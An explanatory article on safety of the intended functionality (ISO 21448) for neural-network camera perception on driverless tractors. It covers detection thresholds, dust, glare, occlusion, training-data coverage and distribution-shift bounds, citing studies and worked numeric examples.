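# Safety of the intended functionality for AI camera perception on highly automated farm machinery

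## What is safety of the intended functionality, and why does it matter for a driverless tractor?

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of safety engineering that deals with harm machines cause when nothing in them has broken. The International Organization for Standardization defines SOTIF in ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what the makers specified or limits on what the technology can do. The idea came from the car industry because the behaviour of driver assistance systems and self-driving cars depends on how well sensors and software make out the surroundings. The behaviour of driverless tractors now depends on this too.

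In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a driverless tractor is pulling a cultivator across a field toward a low evening sun, and a person is standing in its path. The tractor's camera, computer and brakes all work properly, but the person appears in the camera image only as a faint shape inside the glare. The software does not detect the person, so the tractor keeps driving.

Engineers call a driverless tractor a highly automated agricultural machine, meaning that it drives and works without a person continuously controlling it. In *Highly automated agricultural vehicles*, written for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, Sebastian Dittmar of the farm accident insurer SVLFG describes field machines ranging from tiny robots to tractors of more than 300 horsepower. People may not always be straight ahead of the machine. An implement may be much wider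 than the tractor that pulls it, and someone may be standing between the two when the machine sets off. Strangers also turn up in open fields, which is why MIRMI's *ICRA 2025* (2025), a news item from the robotics institute of the Technical University of Munich, lists unexpected human beings among the things such a tractor has to identify. Dittmar, writing while the farm machinery standard ISO 18497 was still under revision, thought most object recognition systems at the time were unsuitable for keeping these machines safe.

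ISO 21448 covers only series-production road vehicles, so it does not formally apply to the tractor. ISO (2019) first issued it as a specification aimed mainly at cars whose driver stays in charge, and the 2022 edition widened it to every level of driving automation. Engineers who work on off-road machines therefore borrow it. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) describes one such project, AGRARSENSE, which adapts the standard's principles to forest machinery because, according to the paper, machinery had no similar standard. The closest work for farm machines comes from Munich, where Lee, Schätzle and colleagues (2024) focused on guarding against the limits of the camera itself in *Image quality safety model for the safety of the intended functionality*.

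### Why functional safety does not cover the case

Functional safety is the older discipline and deals with what happens when a part fails. Its standard is ISO 26262 for cars and ISO 25119 for farm machinery. An engineer considers how the tractor's parts could fail, for example that a camera cable breaks, a memory cell flips or a brake valve sticks. For each failure, the engineer designs a way to detect it and stop the machine.

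The tractor in the evening field passes every one of these checks. The cable carries a signal, the processor calculates correctly, and the brakes would respond to a command. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO 21448 that the functional safety series assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. The tractor has not deviated, because its design leads it to drive on in the evening light. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls functional safety "inward looking", whereas SOTIF covers the surroundings and how well the sensors cope with them.

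ISO separates safety of the intended functionality from functional safety because the remedies differ. A second identical camera on a tractor protects against a broken camera, but the sun would dazzle both. A tractor's inability to see backlit people could still be called a design fault, which functional safety already covers, and ISO concedes that this reading is possible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points to drawbacks of the separation, including the extra effort of keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent and the difficulty of validating a functional safety concept at all when the sensors are noisy.

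Laser scanners have the same problem. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* (2024), from the University of Applied Sciences in Osnabrück and the sensor maker SICK, discusses a tractor with laser scanners that meet the required level of functional safety. The tractor stops when a scanner detects an object in the hazard zone, but it also stops for dust or tall vegetation. The scanner's rating covers faults inside the scanner, not its response to dust or vegetation. The Osnabrück team concludes that functional safety is not the key problem in reliable outdoor perception.

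A low functional safety rating can mislead in the same way. Car engineers rate a possible failure by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. Failures with low combined risk are assigned no safety level and get only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a hands-off driving function whose perception software wrongly judges the road suitable, so that the driver lets go of the wheel when steering is still necessary. Its functional safety analysis put this failure in the lowest category because the driver remains responsible, but its SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injury. The reason for the low rating does not apply to a tractor with an empty cab, because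 there is no driver to take responsibility.

### From image to brake

The tractor's camera delivers a picture many times a second. A neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled example images, searches each picture for objects. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian braking system built to run in a simulator. Its detector, of a widely used type called YOLO, divides the picture into a grid of cells. For each cell, it predicts boxes that might enclose an object, a confidence score for each box, and the kind of object the box holds. Where several boxes overlap on the same object, the software removes the duplicates.

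The AI model outputs a list of boxes marking where objects appear in the image, each with a probable label, such as "person", and a score. The designers must choose a threshold, and the software passes on only the boxes that score above it. If one of these lies in the tractor's path, the control system brakes.

The system can make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, it fails to report a person who is present. In a false alarm, it reports an obstacle where there is none. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network gives the person in the glare a score of 0.35 and a drifting cloud of dust a score of 0.30. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards both and the tractor hits the person. At 0.33, the tractor stops for the person and ignores the dust. If the sun then sinks a little and the person's score drops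 to 0.20, any threshold low enough to detect the person will also stop the tractor for the dust. Distinguishing the two then requires a better image, a better network or another sensor.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each type of error. On a road, a false alarm is dangerous. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) gives the example of a car that brakes for a phantom obstacle and risks being hit from behind. In a field there is usually nobody close behind, so a false alarm mostly wastes time, which argues for a lower threshold than would be safe in a car. But the threshold can't be too low, because a tractor that stops for every puff of dust cannot finish the field. The Osnabrück team describes this as a trade-off between reliability and availability, and expects a sensor with very high reliability to have lower availability. Similar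 trade-offs arise before anyone sets a threshold. One lesson from Borg and colleagues is that the formula for choosing between candidate networks already encodes them, so the whole project team has to agree on it.

### The chain from insufficiency to harm

ISO names the steps that lead from the glare to the injury. It starts with the intended functionality, which is the functionality the makers have specified for the whole vehicle. For the tractor, this might be to follow the planned lines at 10 km/h, work the soil, and stop for any person in the path. The makers may know that their camera performs poorly in low sun and regard that as normal for the technology. The farmer may expect something else, and ISO warns of this mismatch between what a developer intends and what a user expects.

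A functional insufficiency can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the requirements. For example, the makers might require the tractor to detect people standing up but not mention people crouching to mend a hose. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a network that misses too many people in backlit images. Insufficiencies can also occur in the software that plans the vehicle's path, so a tractor that detects a person correctly can still plan to brake too late. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the same analysis to path-planning software for cars.

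An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. Here the triggering condition is the low sun, although Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that for a missed detection it also includes the object that the detector misses. The network outputs no box for the person, so the tractor does not brake. This hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, the potential for a collision. The hazard becomes a hazardous event when a person is in the path, and harm follows if the person does not get out of the way in time.

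A single missed detection is rarely enough to cause harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima stress that braking harder afterwards can make up for a momentary miss, but a persistent one becomes impossible to correct. At 10 km/h the tractor covers about 2.8 metres a second. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, one missed picture uses up 28 centimetres of stopping distance, and three seconds of misses take more than 8 metres. Low sun is a bad trigger because its glare persists across successive pictures.

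The same two authors sort the conditions of a scene by what they affect, which helps an analyst decide what to examine. The colour of the person's jacket changes the image but not the force of a collision. Wet soil lengthens the stopping distance but may leave the image unchanged, so an analyst who looks only at image quality will overlook it. The person's position matters for both the image and the collision.

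People can add to the chain through reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means using the machine in a way its maker did not intend but could have predicted. ISO distinguishes direct misuse, which can trigger the hazardous behaviour, from indirect misuse, which makes its outcome worse. A farmer who starts the tractor in light that the manual rules out commits direct misuse, which counts as a potential triggering condition. A supervisor who is assigned to watch the tractor on a screen but goes to lunch commits indirect misuse, because the absence removes a chance to stop the machine but does not affect what the camera can see. Deliberate tampering and cyberattacks fall outside the definition.

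*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) shows that these definitions are circular, because triggering conditions and insufficiencies are defined as whatever contributes to hazardous behaviour, and hazardous behaviour can only be explained by referring back to them. Running a person over is clearly hazardous, but the definitions don't settle whether the same is true of a tractor that brakes late and stops 40 centimetres from someone's legs. Engineers have to decide that themselves, and ISO lets them do so in an acceptance criterion, the stated level of risk or performance that a maker must show before release. The criterion may include physical limits that fix when a behaviour counts as hazardous, such as a minimum distance to a person.

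### Four classes of scenario

In ISO's sense, a scenario is a short stretch of events in a described setting, such as a tractor approaching in low sun as a person bends down. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the makers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the tractor, the four classes might look like this.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person stands against low sun; in trials the network missed people in such images. | A person stands in the path under an overcast noon sky; in trials the tractor stopped. |
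| **Unknown** | A person in pale clothing stands in thin dust under a low sun; nobody has tried this, and the network would miss the person. | A deer crosses at dusk; nobody has tried this, and the tractor would stop. |

If the tractor's makers never drove a prototype towards a setting sun, the evening case was an unknown hazardous scenario until the accident. If they had seen the network fail in such light, it was already a known hazardous scenario when they released the tractor. After a hazardous scenario is discovered, somebody still has to change the machine or the way people use it to make the scenario harmless.

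According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), an unknown critical scenario can come from a factor nobody thought of or from an untried combination of familiar ones. Sun, dust and pale clothing are all familiar, for example, but the combination may be untested. Ten such factors with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, far more than anyone will stage in a field.

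In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) warn against reading the size of a class as a measure of danger. The size represents the number of scenarios in the class. Their risk depends on how often they occur and how severe their outcomes are, so a thousand rare failures may matter less than one that happens every clear evening.

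If developers argue that a risk is low because a situation is rare, ISO requires them to account for the statistical dependence between the situation and its trigger. Suppose the sun is low and ahead of the tractor during 10% of its working hours, and someone is in the tractor's path during 1% of them. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.1% of working hours. But if people walk out to the field mainly at the end of the day, to collect the machine or check its progress, the figure could approach 1%, ten times as high.

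### The work cycle

ISO 21448 sets out a cycle of work to reduce the risk from both hazardous classes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima follow it clause by clause, and the safety work on the tractor can follow the same order.

The makers first specify what the tractor does and its operational design domain, the conditions in which they design it to work safely. They then identify hazards and set acceptance criteria. If a hazard could not injure anyone, or if the people involved could generally control it, the analysis can stop. A tractor rolling towards a person clearly does not qualify, because the cab is empty and the only person able to react may have their back turned.

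So the engineers next look for causes, in the form of insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They find that low sun is one, and estimate how likely it is to lead to a collision. If the risk is too high, they modify the function. ISO's options include improving the system, restricting what it may do and handing control to someone else. On the tractor, this could mean adding a sensor that sunlight does not dazzle, barring westward passes in the last hour before sunset, or calling a remote operator. Any of these changes the specification, so the engineers then repeat the analysis with the new one.

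Once the risk looks acceptable on paper, testing begins. Verification covers the known hazardous scenarios. For example, the makers put a dummy in front of a low sun and check that the tractor now stops. Validation looks for unknown hazardous scenarios. No list of test cases can cover them all, so the makers have to show by statistical testing that those still undiscovered are rare enough. ISO calls the figure they aim for a validation target and gives the example of an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. If validation reveals a new failure, such as the pale clothing in the dust, that scenario joins the known ones and the makers repeat the process. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria and recommend release or refuse it.

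All this takes a lot of work, even for a small function. Borg and colleagues limited their braking system to a deliberately minimal operating domain in a simulator, and the safety argument for its one machine-learning component still required 34 pieces of evidence.

The cycle is also vague about how to set performance targets for perception. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises ISO 21448 for suggesting that developers break a risk limit for the whole vehicle down into performance figures for its components, without explaining how. For example, a developer might need to work out how many backlit people a tractor's network may miss without exceeding the limit on how often the tractor may hit someone. That number depends on speed, braking distance and how long the misses last, so a detection rate alone is not enough to determine it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose working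 backwards from a collision to the patterns of error that would cause it, such as a certain total time without detection during one approach, and then limiting how often the network may produce those patterns. They demonstrate the method on automated speed control in a car.

Makers' safety work continues after the sale. In 2022, ISO added a clause on the operation phase that obliges them to define, before release, how they will monitor the machine in use. Reichenbächer and colleagues list the kinds of event that recorders in cars can capture for this: emergency reactions by the system, stops in a minimal risk condition, and moments when the driver unexpectedly takes over. The last kind cannot occur on a driverless tractor, which has nobody to take over. If the tractor passes two metres to the side of a person it never detected, it does not brake and records nothing unusual, so the makers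 learn of the near miss only if that person reports it or someone later goes through the stored images.

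## What makes a working camera system miss a person in a field?

A camera system with no faults can miss a person because the image is poor or because the scene is hard to interpret. Evening glare, for example, can reduce a person to a faint shape, leaving the network little to work with. The network might also miss a person lying in tall wheat at noon, even if the image is sharp. Both problems are common on farms, and engineers need to tell them apart because cleaning the lens or checking image quality would not help the network detect the person in the wheat.

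A detector works from differences in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into larger shapes, such as a head above shoulders. The detector's score depends on how closely these shapes resemble the people in the training images. A triggering condition can push the score below the detection threshold by weakening the edges, covering them or arranging them in an unfamiliar way.

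### On the lens

MIRMI names dirt, raindrops and fog as disturbances that can affect a tractor camera's lens. A speck on the cover glass is too close to be in focus, so it appears as a blurred dark patch. Suppose the lens opening is 4 mm wide and the glass sits 20 mm in front of it. A 2 mm grain of soil blocks at most a quarter of the light from any direction, which darkens part of the image but leaves a person visible. A 6 mm splash of mud blocks all the light from a patch nearly 6 degrees across, enough to hide an adult standing 20 metres away.

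Mud on the camera moves with it, so it blocks the same part of every image. A person standing ahead of a tractor that is driving straight also stays in almost the same part of the image, drifting slowly downward as the tractor approaches. The mud can therefore hide all or part of them for several seconds, causing a persistent miss that later braking cannot correct.

A raindrop on the camera glass acts as a small lens, bending light from other parts of the scene into the patch it covers and smearing the image there. Condensation forms when the glass is colder than the dew point of the air, for example when a tractor leaves a cold shed on a humid morning. The droplets spread light from each bright point over the area around it, which blurs both near and far people.

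People are poor judges of how much blur a network can tolerate. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) used depth information from stereo cameras to simulate haze and loss of focus realistically. In some cases, detection performance collapsed after changes that a human viewer could barely notice. *Data Quality Matters* (Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues, 2025) compared a recent YOLO detector's output on 2,126 street images with its output on compressed or computer-generated versions of them. Even small changes altered the results, and accuracy fell most on small objects. The study did not test mud or water, but a distant person covers few pixels in any image, so there is little detail to lose.

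### In the air

Dust and fog hide distant people more than near ones, because light from farther away has to pass more particles. The Beer-Lambert law gives the fraction *t* of light that travels a distance *d* without a particle absorbing or scattering it:

*t* = e^(−β*d*)

The extinction coefficient β expresses how thick the dust or fog is. The particles also scatter daylight into the camera, so a distant person fades into pale grey rather than black. If *J* is an object's brightness in clean air and *A* is the brightness of the dust itself, the camera records:

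*I* = *J**t* + *A*(1 − *t*)

Suppose the person has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the soil behind them 100 and the dust 200, and β is 0.1 per metre. In clean air, the person and the soil differ by 60 units. At 10 metres, 37% of the light gets through. The camera records 141 for the person and 163 for the soil, a difference of 22. The difference shrinks to 8 units at 20 metres and 3 at 30 metres, where camera noise can mask it. The formula assumes an even cloud, but real tillage dust billows, so it may hide a person's legs completely while their head stays visible.

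Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023), in *RB-Dust*, measured how such dust affects a person detector. They hung a camera from a boom about 4 metres above a tractor's track on farmland in Bavaria, during a dry August. A second tractor pulled a disc harrow past a person standing 10, 20 or 30 metres from the camera. They sorted the images by how thoroughly dust covered the person and ran them through Faster R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed detections and false alarms.

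| Distance | Light dust | Medium dust | Heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 20 m | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 30 m | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.10 |

In heavy dust, the detector was close to useless at 20 metres. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because each cell is based on five images against a single background. This is probably why light dust appears to impair detection more at 20 metres than at 30. A network trained on images of people in dust might do better.

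Software can try to reverse the fading by estimating *t* for each part of the image and solving the formula for *J*. With one such method, the score in heavy dust at 20 metres rose from 0.08 to 0.28, but that group had only five images, so finding the person in one more of them could account for the gain. On the team's main set of 200 images, the methods cleared thin dust but had no effect where it was dense, because recovering *J* means dividing by *t*, which magnifies the noise twentyfold when only 5% of the light gets through.

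Fog follows the same law as dust but usually spreads more evenly. Rain draws streaks across the image and also wets the lens. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) compared such conditions by adding artificial weather to 100 ordinary images, 60 of them from car dashboard cameras. The strength was raised in steps of 2.5% until a detector's output changed. Across four detectors, the average strength at first failure was 54% to 70% for fog and 39% to 62% for rain.

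These percentages are settings in an image-editing program, so nobody can convert them into metres of visibility. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN, the best of the four, becomes unreliable above 70% fog. That figure is a poor safety limit because it is the average point of first failure, and the detector must have failed earlier on many of the images. They acknowledge that a limit may have to account for this spread. Good results in simulated weather are also weak evidence that a detector will work behind a harrow. Faster R-CNN is the type of detector that scored 0.08 in the Bavarian dust, although the two teams used different measures and possibly different versions.

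### In the light

Low sun reduces the contrast between a person and the soil, and can erase it. Some sunlight scatters inside the lens and adds the same brightness across the whole image. If the shaded side of a person has a brightness of 20 and the soil 60, the soil is three times as bright. Adding 180 to both gives 200 and 240, so the soil is only 1.2 times as bright. If the scattered light pushes both values above the maximum of 255, the camera records 255 for each, and no later processing can recover the difference.

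A high-dynamic-range camera can record very bright and very dark areas in the same picture. The camera in Bavaria covered up to 140 decibels, which means the brightest light it can register is ten million times as intense as the darkest. Such a sensor delays over-exposure but does not remove the veil of scattered light, because the scattering happens before the light reaches the sensor. Dust on the lens adds to the scattering, so an amount of dust that is acceptable at noon may be too much at sunset.

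In Pettersen and Zhu's tests, three of the four detectors failed at an average of only 17% to 25% artificial brightening. Faster R-CNN never failed, even at full strength, which is so uniform a result that it may reflect the test more than the network. Artificial shadows also caused failures, with average first failures between 10% and 51%. A hard shadow creates an edge where the body has none, and a low sun casts long shadows across a field.

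Darkening looked almost harmless by comparison, with first failures at 89% to 99%. Real dusk is worse than this suggests, because darkening an image in software only scales its values down, whereas in poor light the camera collects less light. A pixel that gathers 10,000 particles of light varies by chance by about 1% from one picture to the next, which rises to about 10% if it gathers only 100. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, but then movement blurs the picture.

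### From the work itself

Field machines create some of their own triggering conditions. The harrow in Bavaria ran only about 5 cm deep at roughly 15 km/h, yet on dry silt loam it raised enough dust to hide a person completely. Buckel and colleagues fitted a compressed-air hose to keep the lens clear during the trials. Most of this dust hangs behind the tractor, but a following wind can carry it forward, and the tractor may drive back into it after turning at the end of the field. Combine harvesters also produce chaff, which can fill the air and stick to the lens.

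Vibration matters most in poor light, when exposures are longer. If a bump swings the camera sideways at 20 degrees a second, the view shifts by 0.4 degrees during a 20-millisecond exposure at dusk, or about 14 pixels with the Bavarian camera. A person 30 metres away is about 32 pixels wide in that camera's image, so the blur covers nearly half their width. At noon, a one-millisecond exposure would limit the blur from the same movement to less than one pixel.

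An implement can also block the view. If a camera is 3 metres above the ground and the top edge of a front-mounted implement is 1.5 metres high and 3 metres ahead of the camera, the implement hides the ground from 3 to 6 metres ahead. Someone lying there to free a jammed part would not appear in the image, even though the rest of the picture is sharp. Unlike dust, this blind area follows from the machine's design, so the makers can calculate it in advance and cover it with a second camera.

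### A sharp image of a hidden or unfamiliar person

Crops hide people much as implements do, but nobody can map the blind area in advance. If a person kneels in wheat 80 cm high and the top of their head is 110 cm above the ground, only the top 30 cm of their body is visible, or about 27% of their kneeling height. A person lying down may be completely hidden.

The most detailed measurements of this effect come from orchards. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) filmed people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. They recorded workers standing, crouching, walking and climbing ladders, and used a mannequin to represent people who fall or lie in the row. They trained several networks on these images, including one of their own design and RPN+BF, which was then the leading method on a benchmark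 of city pedestrians. Each network's score is the average percentage of people it detected at false-alarm rates between roughly one a second and one every two minutes.

| People in the image | Own network | RPN+BF |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70% visible | 67.3 | 52.1 |
| 30% to 70% visible | 47.2 | 31.8 |
| Less than 30% visible | 16.8 | 9.9 |
| Small in the image | 47.6 | 15.7 |
| Standing, walking or crouching | 62.7 | 48.8 |
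| Lying, falling or on a ladder | 41.1 | 14.0 |

Networks have improved much since 2017, so the absolute scores are out of date. Better networks will not eliminate the drop in scores from visible to hidden people, because the camera cannot see the parts of a body that leaves cover. The person kneeling in the wheat would fall into the group with less than 30% visible. Pezzementi and colleagues note that even humans find such people very hard to identify from a single image.

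A camera system can also miss someone because of their posture, even if they are lying in full view on bare soil. The box around a lying person is often wider than it is tall, and the features inside it are turned sideways. The team's network learned a separate template for each of 25 box shapes, including five added for unusual postures. The team thinks the separate templates explain much of the network's lead over RPN+BF, which used the same box shapes but a single classifier for all of them.

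The training images also mattered. The network scored 13.0 on unusual postures when the team trained it only on images from the orange grove, where about one in 17 showed such a posture. It scored 37.6 when they trained it only on images from the apple orchard, where the share was about one in six. The two versions scored nearly the same on ordinary postures. The trees may account for some of the gap, because most of the test images of unusual postures probably also came from the apple orchard.

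Three of the four detectors the team tested were better at detecting people in motion, even though they examined one image at a time and so could not use the movement itself. The team attributes this to walking people being hidden less often and spending less time far away. Someone kneeling in one spot to repair a hose is therefore more likely to be missed, for several reasons.

Children are harder to detect than adults, partly because they are smaller. A child 1.1 metres tall and 30 metres away looks as tall as an adult at 48 metres, so the tractor has to be closer before the child covers as many pixels as an adult would. Children also have different proportions from adults, and a network trained on few images of children may give them lower scores even at the same size in the image.

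Clothing can make a person easier or harder to detect. In the orchards, the background was mostly green and brown, while people's clothes varied as much as they do in a city, so people were often easier to pick out by colour. A worker in a brown jacket on bare soil is harder to pick out. In the formula for dust, this person has almost no difference in brightness from the soil, even in clean air. From a distance, a random pattern in the foliage can also look like a person in dark clothes. The team's network performed better on small figures partly because its templates covered a wide area around each one, including cues such as shadows on the ground.

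### Recordings of people in fields

Makers need images of all these situations to train networks and to find where they fail. The orchard dataset holds 76,662 labelled images of people, but they show only eleven individuals. City images did not fill the gap, and when Pezzementi and colleagues added a large set of city pedestrian images to the training data, their network's overall score fell slightly, from 59.4 to 57.0.

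The early reference for open fields is *FieldSAFE*, a Danish recording by Kragh, Christiansen and colleagues (2017). They mowed grass for about two hours with a tractor fitted with cameras, a thermal camera, a laser scanner and radar. Adult and child mannequins stood in the field, and four people walked across the tractor's path, sometimes sitting or lying down. The paper reports no detection results, and all the data come from one 3.3-hectare field on one October day. The team wanted to add other farm settings and a wider range of light and weather.

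More recent recordings are narrower in other ways. *FrustumFusionNets* (2025) presents 1,295 labelled frames from a tractor, with people sitting, squatting and leaning, but the tractor was on roads. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) uses recordings from a weeding robot in French rapeseed and maize. People appear only occasionally among the tarpaulins, fence posts and hoses, and the full set is confidential. In *A survey of datasets for computer vision in agriculture*, Heider, Gunreben and colleagues (2025) list 45 datasets of field images but still find large, high-quality public ones scarce. They attribute this to the variety of crops and tasks, the effort of collecting data and many researchers' reluctance to publish theirs.

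Dust is one example of a gap in open data. In 2023, Buckel and colleagues knew of no open dataset that showed people in dust, and they contributed 45 images to help fill the gap.

### Which safeguards can help

Software can measure signs of a degraded image, such as blur, low contrast and large areas of pure white, without knowing whether a person is present. A runtime monitor, such as the image quality safety model from Lee and colleagues, can therefore warn that the image is no longer good enough, and the machine can slow down, clean the lens or stop.

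A sharp image of a person in an unusual posture would pass such a check. More training images of that posture can help, and so may a monitor that compares new images with the training data. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality*, another study by Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, examines this kind of monitor. But a person lying 30 metres away takes up a tiny part of an otherwise ordinary field image, so a comparison of whole images could easily miss them. The developers of the French weeding robot avoided the need for examples of people by training the network only on images without obstacles, so that it would flag anything that departs from a normal field.

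A different sensor can make up for poor light or camouflage. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) recommends thermal cameras because people often stand out clearly from natural backgrounds in thermal images, especially in low light or shadow. They stand out less when the sun heats the soil to near skin temperature, and dense leaves block heat radiation as well as visible light. Laser scanners work in the dark, but Pezzementi and colleagues point out that they cannot by themselves distinguish a person from some plants that the machine should drive over.

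When the crop hides a person completely, an image monitor cannot raise an alarm because nothing is wrong with the image. More training cannot help the network either, because no part of the person is visible. The remaining options are to look from another angle, for example with a drone, or to keep people out of the field while the machine works.

Many real cases combine a degraded image with a person who is hard to see. In the dust calculation above, the difference in brightness between a person and the soil fell from 60 units in clean air to 22 at 10 metres in dust. If a brown coat reduces the initial difference to 15, about 5 units remain under the same conditions. An image good enough to detect one person may therefore be too poor to detect another. Anyone who sets a limit for image quality has to decide who the machine must still detect.

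## Why do the training data define what counts as acceptable behaviour?

The makers of a driverless tractor can write the requirement "stop for any person in the path", but they cannot write down what a person looks like to a camera, so a neural network learns that from example images. Some engineers conclude that the examples are the real specification, and that the makers can vouch for the tractor only in scenes like the ones they collected. Lee and colleagues take this view in their 2025 study of runtime monitoring, which describes the acceptable behaviour of AI technology as "assessed based on the distribution of its training data". The training distribution is the range of scenes from which the images came and how often each kind occurs.

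On the rival view, engineers start from the possible accidents, work out what the tractor must do to avoid them, and only then ask whether the data are good enough. The choice matters because people lying in a field may be so rare in the data that a network can miss many of them and still pass its tests.

### From examples to a specification

For most of the tractor's software, engineers can write the specification first. A brake controller might have to apply full pressure within 200 milliseconds of a stop command, and a test can check that. A similar rule for recognising people is hard to write. "An upright shape with a head above its shoulders" excludes someone kneeling to mend a hose, and a rule loose enough to include that person may also include a sack of seed. Any rule would also have to work on pixel values, and the same jacket produces quite different values at noon and at dusk.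 *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2023) studies pedestrian detection for cars and lists both writing the specification and meeting it among the main difficulties.

The makers collect images, and labellers draw a box around each person. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its output is from the labellers' boxes, averaged over the training images. The labels therefore define correct behaviour in cases that no written requirement covers. If the labellers don't mark a boot sticking out of the wheat, the network learns to treat such boots as background.

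The number of examples also matters because training reduces the average error across all images. A kind of scene that makes up 1% of the images gets roughly 1% of the weight. Manufacturers who film mostly standing workers therefore give standing workers priority, even if unintentionally.

The makers then test the network on images they kept out of training. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, note that developers usually split one large dataset into training and test images, so both parts come from the same distribution. If a team recorded everything in Bavaria in June, a good test score is evidence that the network works in those conditions, but it is little evidence of how the network will perform in November, when the soil is wet and people wear dark coats. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection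 in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, add that training and test data are always incomplete and may contain too few of the cases that matter for safety.

Together, these steps support treating the training data as the specification. There is no written description of a person to check the network against, and test results apply only to scenes sampled in the same way as the test scenes. The network may well work on other scenes, but nobody has shown that it does. Lee and colleagues therefore want to keep the perception system within a safe envelope, and they propose checking each image during operation with their image quality safety model.

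### How far test results carry over

Mathematics can make "scenes like the test scenes" more precise. Let *z* be a scene, meaning an image together with the truth about where any person is. Let *P* be the distribution of the training and test scenes, and *Q* the distribution of the scenes the tractor meets in the field. The loss *L*(*z*) lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, it is 1 if the network misses a person and 0 otherwise. The expected error is the average loss:

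*R*(*P*) = E[*L*(*z*)] with *z* drawn from *P*

*R*(*Q*) = E[*L*(*z*)] with *z* drawn from *Q*

The makers can estimate *R*(*P*) from their test images, but the safety of the tractor depends on *R*(*Q*). How far apart the two can be depends on the total variation distance between the distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions can give the same event:

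TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets of scenes *A*

A set *A* might be "all scenes with dust" or "all scenes with a child in low sun". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scenes in common. The two expected errors can differ by at most this distance:

|*R*(*Q*) − *R*(*P*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The proof is short. The scenes in which the network misses someone form a set *M*, so *R*(*P*) = *P*(*M*) and *R*(*Q*) = *Q*(*M*). These two probabilities cannot differ by more than the largest difference over all sets. If the loss can also take values between 0 and 1, for example as a partial penalty for a badly placed box, the average loss equals an integral of probabilities:

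*R*(*P*) = ∫₀¹ *P*(*L* > *t*) d*t*

For each threshold *t*, the set of scenes with a loss above *t* has probabilities under *P* and *Q* that differ by at most TV(*P*, *Q*). Integrating these probabilities over *t* from 0 to 1 keeps the difference within the same bound.

This limit can be loose. Suppose the tractor's scenes fall into three types, and scenes of each type look the same in the test data and in the field.

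| Scene | Share of test data | Share in the field | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, sun high | 90% | 70% | 1% |
| Low sun | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| Dust | 2% | 15% | 30% |

Low sun is 7 percentage points more common in the field than in the test data, and dust is 13 points more common, so the total variation distance is 0.20. The miss rate is 1.9% on the test data and about three times as high in the field, at about 6%, but the bound allows up to 21.9%. For the rate to rise by the full 20 points, the network would have to miss everyone in low sun and dust and nobody in clear air. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it allows errors on any set of scenes, whereas a network's design restricts the patterns its errors can form.

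The distance is also hard to measure. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that it tends to be very large and that finite samples give poor estimates of it. With three scene types, the distance is easy to calculate from their shares. Raw images, however, are almost never identical, so a naive comparison of June's images with July's finds no overlap and gives a distance of 1, even if the fields look alike.

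Theorists get around this by counting only the differences that networks of a given kind could pick up. They take pairs of such networks, compare how often each pair disagrees on *P* and on *Q*, and use the largest gap, *d*. The bound then becomes:

*R*(*Q*) ≤ *R*(*P*) + *d* + λ

Here λ is the lowest total error that any single network of that kind could achieve on the two distributions. Makers can estimate *d* from unlabelled field images, but to find λ they need labelled field images, and the lack of these caused the problem.

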